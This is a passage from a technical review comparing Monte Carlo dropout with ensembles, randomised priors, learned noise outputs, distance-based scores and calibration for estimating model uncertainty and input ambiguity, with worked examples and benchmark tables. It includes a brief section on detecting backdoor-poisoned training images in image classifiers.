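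The variances of four class probabilities can add up to at most 0.75, so a score of 5.614 was probably computed from the raw class scores. With dropout just before the last layer, the variance of the raw scores grows with the square of the units' contributions to the output. If an attack made all the contributions five times as large, the variance would rise 25-fold, which is about the increase from 0.222 to 5.614. The attack may therefore have raised the variance by making the network's wrong answer stronger. A stronger wrong answer usually has less spread when measured on probabilities, as in the CIFAR-10 attack that continued past the first error.

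Other detectors now disturb the input instead of the network. In *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) cover one part of an image at a time and measure how much the network's confidence changes. The confidence changes more for altered images, and their detector's accuracy was over 62% in most cases and 96.5% at best. Small alterations are still hard to detect with newer methods. Against one iterative attack, the detection score of *USAD* (2026) was 0.196 at the smallest alteration and 0.961 at three times that size.

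### Training data with a hidden trigger

Some attackers tamper with the training data instead. In a backdoor attack, they add a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and label those images with a class of their choice. The trained network behaves normally on images without the trigger but assigns the attacker's class to images that contain it.

In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used dropout to find poisoned images before the network goes into use. They expected disagreement to be unusually low on these images because a trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a real object. It was unusually low for most of the attacks they tried. But with a subtler trigger that warps the image, disagreement on poisoned images sometimes matched or exceeded that on clean ones.

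They therefore replaced the spread with a different score:

score = confidence with dropout off − average probability of the same class with dropout on

The score is the network's confidence with dropout off minus its average confidence over three passes with dropout on. A poisoned image whose confidence falls from 0.99 to an average of 0.97 scores 0.02, while a clean image that falls from 0.99 to 0.20 scores 0.79. The dropout rate must be high enough to destroy the ordinary features of an image but not the link between trigger and class. At such a rate, about 80% of passes on clean CIFAR-10 images changed the predicted class, mostly to the attacker's class, while the predictions for poisoned images hardly changed.

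On CIFAR-10, the method caught an average of 99.4% of poisoned images across seven attacks and flagged 13.6% of clean ones. False alarms matter more when poisoning is rare. In the attack that poisoned 1% of the 50,000 training images, the reported rates imply that the method flagged about 490 poisoned images and 9,100 clean ones. Li, Chen and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to defeat the method, and it caught at least 96.7% of the poisoned images. Those attacks may have been weak, because they applied the evasive part of their training only once every 50 steps.

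This success does not depend on the Bayesian interpretation. Li, Chen and colleagues trained the networks without dropout, so the masks did not sample from a fitted approximation to a posterior. Their score also measures a change in the average rather than disagreement among samples. Dropout here shows which predictions stay stable when parts of the network are switched off. The most stable predictions are the suspicious ones, so a system that checked only inputs with high disagreement would let most of these poisoned images through.

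## Methods that measure model uncertainty and input ambiguity separately

Monte Carlo dropout estimates model uncertainty from the spread between passes and input ambiguity from the entropy within each pass. The dropout masks affect both estimates, so neither is an independent check on the other. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists dropout as a method that captures only model uncertainty, though users can combine it with an estimate of ambiguity. Most alternatives replace one part of the dropout procedure, and none fixes all its faults.

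### Ensembles

An ensemble replaces the random masks with separately trained networks:

1. Set up M copies of the network with different random starting weights.
2. Train each copy separately, usually with the examples in a different order.
3. Run every trained network once on the new input.
4. Calculate the average, the entropies and the mutual information as for dropout, with networks in place of passes.

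The spread then shows how much the answer depends on chance differences in training. No dropout rate sets its size, and because the networks share no weights, they can learn quite different solutions. That is why combining differently seeded dropout networks widened the intervals where data were missing. But all the networks learn from the same examples, and nothing in their training makes them disagree on inputs unlike those examples. If one network learns from the recordings that any sharp sound is a cough, the others probably will too.

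The main drawback of ensembles is training time. Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a single network on ImageNet and about 25 for an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the times were half an hour and five hours. Small ensembles also measure the spread of predictions imprecisely. If outputs are normally distributed, a variance estimated from ten members has a typical error of nearly half the true value. Reducing that error to a quarter of the true value takes about 33 members, which means training 23 more networks, whereas dropout only requires more passes through the same network.

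Using an ensemble of networks instead of dropout masks can also change how the total uncertainty divides between the two kinds. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) reports an average predictive entropy of 0.009 for dropout, of which mutual information made up 0.002 (22%), and 0.021 for an ensemble, of which it made up 0.013 (62%). On the same task, a doctor would therefore attribute most of the uncertainty to the images when using dropout but to the model when using the ensemble. We can't tell from these averages which attribution would be right.

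### Randomised prior functions

Ensemble members can agree far from the data for no good reason. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of agents that have never received a reward. Every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places that no agent has visited, and the ensemble then has no reason to explore. The paper's remedy is to give each member a fixed random network, which acts as its prior:

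1. Draw a random network pₖ and never train it.
2. Make a noisy or resampled copy of the training data.
3. Train a second network fₖ so that the sum fₖ + pₖ fits this copy.
4. Repeat for each member, and use the spread of the sums as model uncertainty.

Suppose the target at a training input is 5, and two members' fixed networks output 1 and −2 there. The trainable networks learn to add 4 and 7, so both sums are 5. At a distant input, the fixed networks might output 3 and −4. If the trainable networks still add about 4 and 7, the sums are about 7 and 3, and the members disagree.

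For linear regression with bell-shaped noise and a bell-shaped prior, the paper proves that this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior, provided that the added noise has the right variance and training includes a matching weight penalty. If the model has to learn a single average, the variance across members is

1 / (n/σ² + 1/λ),

where n is the number of observations, σ² the noise variance and λ the prior variance. With σ² and λ both equal to 1, ten observations give a variance of 0.091 and twenty give 0.048. Duplicating the data therefore almost halves the spread, whereas dropout at a fixed rate would leave it unchanged.

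The guarantee does not extend to deep networks. A trainable network may generalise in a way that partly cancels the fixed network paired with it, and the user still has to choose how large the random functions should be. Each prediction also requires running both networks. The method improves only the estimate of model uncertainty, so input ambiguity needs a separate estimate.

### A learned noise output

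Gal and Ghahramani's original method added the same noise variance to every prediction. *CLEAR* (2025) credits Kendall and Gal with extending Monte Carlo dropout to model the noise explicitly. In their version the network has two outputs for each input, a prediction μ and a noise variance s. For numerical targets, the usual training loss is

(y − μ)² / (2s) + ½ ln s.

If the squared error on some kind of input is typically 4, this loss is lowest when s is 4. A smaller s raises the loss by giving the errors more weight, and a larger s raises it through the logarithm. The network can therefore learn where the targets are noisy without anyone labelling the noise.

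At prediction time, de Jong and colleagues describe the two estimates as follows:

- Input ambiguity is the average of s over the passes.
- Model uncertainty is the variance of μ over the passes.

If three passes give predictions of 4, 5 and 6 with noise variances of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the ambiguity is 2.0 and the model uncertainty is 0.67. The additional output requires almost no extra computation, and it responds to noisy targets, which the spread in Verdoja and Kyrki's small network hardly did. The model uncertainty estimate still depends on the masks, so the critics' objections to it still apply. The ambiguity estimate also has a weakness, because s is itself a prediction. It absorbs errors from a poorly fitted model and is unreliable far from the training data.

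For classification, the network predicts a mean and a variance for each logit. To compute an uncertainty score, the software draws logits from a normal distribution, converts each draw into probabilities, averages them and takes the entropy. The score measures input ambiguity if the distribution uses the learned variance, and model uncertainty if it uses the variance across dropout passes. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) extended this method from dropout to other techniques and found that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best. It recommends 100 draws because using fewer can change the predicted class.

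### Varying the input

Test-time augmentation varies the input while keeping the network fixed. The user makes several altered copies of an input, for example by flipping or slightly rotating an image, runs the network once on each with dropout off, and measures the average and spread of the outputs. The method needs no retraining. Ayhan and Berens use it to estimate input ambiguity in a 2018 paper cited by Hofman and colleagues.

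However, the spread alone is a poor measure of ambiguity. If a scrawl is halfway between a 1 and a 7, the network may give 0.5 for every altered copy, so the spread is zero. The spread measures how much the answer depends on details that should not matter. This can help find errors, and altered inputs did so better than dropout in the segmentation study. But the user must choose alterations instead of a dropout rate, and a bad choice can change the correct answer. For example, turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

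### Distance from the training data

Foong and colleagues' dropout networks were as certain in a gap between clusters as at the clusters themselves. Distance methods measure directly how far an input lies from the training data, usually in the network's last hidden layer:

1. Run the training examples through the trained network and record the features in that layer.
2. Calculate the average feature vector for each class, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together.
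3. Run the new input once and record its features, z.
4. Calculate its distance from the nearest class average.

The Mahalanobis distance d takes account of how much the features normally vary:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have means of 2 and 1 and variances of 4 and 0.25. An input at (5, 1) is 3 units from the mean along the feature that varies more, so its Mahalanobis distance d is 1.5 (d² = 3²/4 = 2.25). An input at (2, 3) is only 2 units from the mean, but along the feature that varies less, so its d is 4 (d² = 2²/0.25 = 16), which makes it the more unusual input.

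Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) turns such distances into a density. It fits a bell curve to each class and adds the curves together, so a low total marks an unfamiliar input. In the example, the density is 0.052 at (5, 1) and about a thousand times lower, 0.00005, at (2, 3). DDU also trains the network with spectral normalisation, a constraint meant to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs. Without it, a network might give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one.

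Both methods need only one run per input, plus the stored averages and covariances, and they use no dropout masks that could distort the score. However, they measure familiarity, and a network can be wrong about an input that looks familiar. Distance did still help to find errors in the cough study.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared nineteen methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* and found Mahalanobis distance the best at telling corrupted ImageNet photographs from clean ones. DDU, which uses a similar idea, was the worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. Mahalanobis distance had an advantage because it was the only method trained to detect these corruptions at this strength, and its lead disappeared at the next strength up. It was also poor at ranking errors among ordinary photographs.

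### What calibration can and cannot repair

A confidence score is calibrated if about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Temperature scaling is the most common way to achieve this. The user sets aside some labelled examples, finds the number T that gives the lowest loss on them, and divides every logit by it:

p(class k) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

With two classes, a logit of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. Dividing the logit by T = 2 lowers it to 1 and the confidence to 0.73. The predicted class never changes, and the network needs no retraining.

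Dropout uncertainty scores are often criticized for being too high or too low throughout, and calibration can correct this. But a strictly increasing correction cannot improve how well the scores rank errors, because it preserves their order. If an error has an uncertainty of 0.3 and a correct answer has 0.2, the error still has the higher score after the correction. Error-detection AUROC and the order of referrals therefore stay the same.

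With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, an input with logits of 1.3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.65, and one with logits of 0.5, 0 and −8 has a confidence of 0.62. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.49 and 0.56, so the order reverses. This happens because the first input has two rival classes that gain much probability and the second has only one. The ranking can get better or worse, since the temperature is not fitted to optimize it. Mucsányi and colleagues found that temperature scaling greatly reduced calibration error on ImageNet but left error detection roughly unchanged.

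In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) object that a single temperature treats all inputs alike. They use two temperatures for different combinations of confidence and uncertainty. They also argue that no correction after training can overcome the limited range of posteriors that dropout masks can represent.

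*JUCAL* (2026) calibrates input ambiguity and model uncertainty separately. It compares ambiguity to several doctors who all say they are unsure, and model uncertainty to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. Scaling the two separately can change how inputs rank by total uncertainty, even when each correction is an increasing function. Suppose one input has an ambiguity of 0.60 and a model uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.40 and 0.20. The first has the higher total, 0.65 against 0.60. If calibration shows that the model uncertainty should be twice as large, the totals become 0.70 and 0.80, and the second input ranks higher. *CLEAR* similarly criticizes dropout and ensembles for adding the two components in a fixed one-to-one ratio.

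Retraining is another option, since it can change both scale and ranking. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) searched for better dropout rates and layer sizes and added predictive entropy to the training loss. On an artificial dataset of two circles, calibration error fell from 7.20% to 3.36%, while accuracy stayed at 96.5%. The share of answers that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain rose from 91% to 93%, or by about four of the 200 test points. They intend the new loss to raise entropy on wrong answers, but their printed formula penalises entropy on every answer. The gain in calibration may therefore come mostly from the search over settings.

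### Dropout against the alternatives

Hofman and colleagues ran the same tests on most of these methods in November 2026. The first column for each dataset gives accuracy after the system rejects its most uncertain cases, averaged over all rejection rates. The second and third columns give the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The unfamiliar images resemble the training data in the second column and are very different from it in the third.

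| | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Similar | Different | ImageNet: accuracy | Similar | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Learned logit noise | 0.994 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 0.918 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| DDU | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
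| Temperature scaling | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |

Dropout did worse than a single ordinary network in five of the six columns and no better in the sixth. The accuracy columns partly reflect how accurate each network was to begin with, but the detection columns do not. On CIFAR-10, dropout's model uncertainty was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than a score that needed only one run.

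The ensemble beat the single network everywhere, though by only 0.006 on the similar ImageNet images. The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, which may have left the ensemble's members too alike. DDU was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but fell far behind on the similar ImageNet images, so results on small photographs are a poor basis for choosing a method for large ones.

Separate estimates should matter most in active learning, because a label helps little if the input is merely ambiguous. Hofman and colleagues let each method choose its own training examples, once by model uncertainty and once by total uncertainty. On an artificial dataset of numerical measurements, dropout averaged 65.5% accuracy over the run when choosing by model uncertainty and 82.2% when choosing by total uncertainty. An ensemble averaged 78.3% and 85.7%, respectively. A single network that chose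 at random reached 87.5%. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of letters, dropout performed about equally well with either measure.

Hofman and colleagues suggest that total uncertainty works because ambiguity is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are informative. They add that the problem may be poor estimates of model uncertainty rather than the idea of using it.

### Objections to splitting the entropy

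Dropout and ensemble methods usually split predictive entropy into expected entropy, which is taken to measure input ambiguity, and mutual information, which is taken to measure model uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept that the two terms add up to predictive entropy but deny that they measure these quantities.

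Their main example is a model that has no information about an input with two possible classes, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The expected entropy is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is 0.28, each out of a maximum of 1. This counts most of the uncertainty as ambiguity, although the model has no evidence that the input is ambiguous. If only the probabilities 0 and 1 are plausible, and equally so, the model has more information, but the mutual information rises to 1 bit. Image B, where the passes split between 0.1 and 0.9, has a mutual information of 0.53 bits, almost twice the value for a model with no information.

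Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than lack of knowledge. A defender can reply that it is still useful for its original purpose in active learning, which was to estimate how much labeling an input should help determine which prediction is right.

Another objection is that mutual information can differ between two equally wide ranges of plausible probabilities, depending on where they lie. Wimmer and colleagues report a mutual information of 0.04 when the probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 when they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. The second figure looks like a mistake, because direct calculation gives 0.039 for the first range and 0.043 for the second. The score still depends on where the range lies, but the effect in this example is small.

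The additive form causes more problems because expected entropy and mutual information must sum to at most 1 bit, so an input with the maximum expected entropy must have zero mutual information. If a network gives 0.5 on every pass for an input unlike anything it has seen, its scores are identical to those for image A, where 0.5 is correct because the scrawl is ambiguous. Running more passes would not distinguish the two cases, nor would adding ensemble members if they all give 0.5, but a distance score might.

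Expected entropy also depends on how much the model has learned, because it is an average over the model's imperfect predictions. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles and another approximate Bayesian method on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets. The ambiguity of the images did not change, so the estimate should have stayed level, but in three of four cases it fell as the data grew. They did not test dropout, but De Jong and colleagues did and found that the estimate rose. The direction probably depends on how long the networks train on the small subsets.

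### Whether the two estimates move independently

Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between estimated model uncertainty and estimated input ambiguity for twelve methods, including dropout and ensembles. The correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Sorting the images by either estimate would therefore give much the same order.

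De Jong and colleagues reply that a high correlation does not prove that a method has failed to separate model uncertainty from input ambiguity. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, both kinds of uncertainty are high for the same images, and accurate estimates of the two will correlate. Mucsányi and colleagues had considered this and put the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. But they calculated that figure from annotator disagreement and the networks' own estimates of model uncertainty. Errors in those estimates would tend to lower the figure, so the true correlation could be higher.

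Mucsányi and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.15 between Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary network's own uncertainty. They consider such weakly correlated pairs promising for estimating the two kinds of uncertainty separately. But each score must also track its own kind of uncertainty, since random numbers would have a low correlation too. Mahalanobis distance did this clearly only for the corruptions it was tuned on.

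De Jong and colleagues avoid the problem by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. They shrank the training set to raise model uncertainty, and separately swapped labels at random to raise ambiguity. In each experiment, the matching estimate should have a correlation of 1 with the fall in accuracy, and the other estimate should have a correlation of 0. Their error score averages the four differences from these targets, so 0 is perfect. A method that reported the same total for both kinds of uncertainty would score 0.5 if that total tracked accuracy perfectly.

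| | CIFAR-10 | Clothing pictures | Wine measurements | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, entropy split | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.645 | 0.608 |
| Ensemble, entropy split | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| Flipout, entropy split | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.337 | 0.448 |
| Dropout, noise output | 0.661 | 0.673 | 0.778 | 0.803 |
| Ensemble, noise output | 0.659 | 0.439 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Flipout, another Bayesian approximation, draws random weights around learned averages. De Jong and colleagues name ensembles as the best method, but in their table Flipout has the lowest average error and dropout has the lowest error on both image datasets. On the wine and brain data, dropout did worse than 0.5, a score a method could get without separating the two kinds of uncertainty at all. The image result is one of the better ones for dropout, and it fits the earlier finding that dropout's mutual information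 fell as CIFAR-10 grew.

The learned noise output did badly with dropout on all four datasets. When de Jong and colleagues swapped more labels, its scores for model uncertainty and input ambiguity both rose, so the model uncertainty score also reflected label noise. These experiments concern classification, where the noise acts on unobserved logits. They do not show that the method fails for numerical targets, where each observed error gives direct evidence about the noise.

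An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet came closest to isolating model uncertainty. Its mutual information, the estimate of model uncertainty, followed the size of the training set and barely changed when labels were swapped, with a correlation of 0.015 where 0 is ideal. Its expected entropy, the estimate of input ambiguity, failed the test because it had a correlation of 0.947 with the accuracy changes that came from dataset size. When de Jong and colleagues instead fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, the two estimates became almost indistinguishable, and model uncertainty was very small throughout. This matters because many applied systems start from pretrained networks. The test also averages over whole datasets, so a good score does not guarantee that the split is right for any one input.

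### Images that several people have labelled

Estimates of ambiguity are easier to check when many people have labelled the same image, because their disagreement gives an outside measure of it. Mucsányi and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet for several methods, including dropout. Every method except Mahalanobis distance had a rank correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels, while Mahalanobis distance had practically none. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the best of up to fourteen scores for each method, but ties in the human labels make a correlation of 1 impossible.

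More recent studies provide less evidence about dropout. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) uses dropout with predictive entropy, which measures model uncertainty and input ambiguity together, so its comparison with human labels cannot test whether dropout separates the two. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, leave dropout to future work and examine eight networks of different designs. They used CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. The networks were unanimous on 78% of the images that divided people and on 93% of those that did not.

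The 78% overstates the problem, because one dissenting vote was enough for an image to count as divided, and most of the disagreement was slight. The rank correlation between each network's entropy and the human entropy is a fairer measure. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.42 to 0.55 on pictures of facial expressions. Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the training labels are a likely reason for the difference. The facial-expression labels came from majority votes among several annotators, while each CIFAR-10 training image had a single label. Both training sets included only the final label for each image, not how many people had disagreed with it.

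Training on labels for annotator disagreement considerably improves estimates of input ambiguity. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the ambiguity score was 0.785 with these labels, 0.523 with a learned noise output and no such labels, and 0.356 with a simpler baseline. The score for model uncertainty stayed between 0.279 and 0.287 throughout, so that estimate remained weak even when the ambiguity estimate improved.
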